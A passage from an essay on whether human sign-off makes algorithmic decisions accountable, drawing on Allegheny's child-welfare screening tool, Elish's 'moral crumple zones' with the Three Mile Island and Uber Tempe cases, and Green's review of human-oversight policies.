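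A worker can best explain a decision when she has considered the case herself. She can tell the parents that a teacher reported a bruise and that an earlier investigation found a similar injury. If she acted because the score was 17, she can explain her decision only as well as she understands how the software produced the score, and Allegheny's tool did not show that. Her signature doesn't explain it either, and in Europe the agency may have to. In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice held that people subject to an automated decision can obtain an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach it.

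An appeal needs a human reviewer, but the first decision does not necessarily need a human. If software refuses someone a loan, a person can reconsider and grant it the next day. For many decisions, promptly reviewing the cases that people contest may protect them better than having a person hurriedly approve every case. This works badly for the hotline, because nobody can undo a visit and a child whose case the agency closed is unlikely to appeal.

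Personal responsibility may also lead people to take more care. But Albright's bail research suggested that people who expect blame mainly when they depart from the machine's advice have a reason to follow it. To encourage independent judgement, an agency would have to ask workers for reasons when they accept a score as well as when they reject one.

The responsible person can be someone earlier in the process, such as the engineer who set the pump's limits. She can explain why the controller stops the pump at a certain vibration, and she can change the limit if it was wrong. The manufacturer can share the liability. Under an EU directive that covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, software counts as a product, and a manufacturer can be liable for an injury caused by a defect even if it wasn't at fault. The directive doesn't cover damage to property used only for business,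 so the plant and its supplier would have to settle who pays for a wrecked pump by contract or under national law.

### Blaming the nearest person

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a person's presence in an automated system may hide responsibility instead of establishing it. She compares the human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. When a complex system fails, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* quotes her observation that this can happen accidentally or intentionally.

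One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open and was letting cooling water escape, but a light in the control room indicated only that the signal to close the valve had been sent. Operators misunderstood the situation and made the serious mistake of reducing the flow of cooling water, but the designers had given them a misleading display.

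A 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how hard it can be to divide the blame. A car that Uber was testing in self-driving mode hit and killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across the road. The employee whose job was to supervise the car had been looking at her phone, which the National Transportation Safety Board identified as the probable cause. The board also found that Uber had supervised its operators poorly and had done too little to keep them from growing complacent as they watched the automation. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber. The employee later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

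Elish's objection means that an investigation shouldn't stop at the last person who could in theory have intervened. Operators can still be at fault, and this one could have put down her phone. But before blaming her, investigators should establish whether she had the information to recognise the error, enough time to act, and the authority and means to change the outcome. The analyst who missed the warning before the East Palestine derailment would have a strong defence on both time and authority.

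The objection is especially serious for the argument that people are too slow. If a company keeps a person in charge of a decision she has no time to make, she can't prevent the harm but may still take the blame. Removing her approval step would at least make it clear that the people who chose and designed the system are responsible.

### Green's review and the case for testing

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, extends this criticism from single accidents to the law. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms in government. The policies take three approaches: restricting solely automated decisions, stressing people's discretion to depart from the algorithm, and requiring human involvement to be "meaningful".

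Green finds two flaws in these policies. The research he reviews suggests that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect, such as spotting and correcting an algorithm's errors. He argues that the policies therefore create a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm on the grounds that a person will check it, and then blame that person when it causes harm.

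He proposes making institutions, rather than individual reviewers, mainly responsible for oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and give evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. It could then go ahead only if the public or its representatives reviewed and approved the justification.

Green's survey shows how 41 policies describe oversight, but it didn't measure how well people performed under them. His conclusion about human ability comes from other research, whose results are more mixed than a general claim of failure suggests. Allegheny's workers, for example, caught understated scores much better than overstated ones. Neither a blanket judgement that people can't oversee algorithms nor a law that assumed they can would account for this difference.

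Defenders of human oversight can therefore reply that institutions should test it before relying on it, which is part of Green's proposal. Before launch, the hotline agency could give workers past cases, with realistic calls and records, and falsify some of the scores. If the test included 14 independent cases with wrong scores and workers corrected all of them, the agency could be 95% confident that workers would catch at least 80% of such errors. A test designed to allow one miss would need 22 such cases. The agency should test high and low errors separately, count how many correct scores workers override, and give workers no more time than they would have on a busy day.

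If the workers fail the test, the agency can show them the tool's inputs, reduce their workload or decide not to use the tool. It shouldn't launch the tool anyway and list the workers as a safeguard. It should also name the official who judged the test results good enough, because she chose the arrangement and had time to think about it.

A good result wouldn't settle whether the public should accept the tool, so Green wants approval from outside the agency. The result also might not last, because workers who know they are being tested may check more carefully than they will six months later. The agency would therefore have to keep planting errors after the launch, taking the same precautions as a bank.
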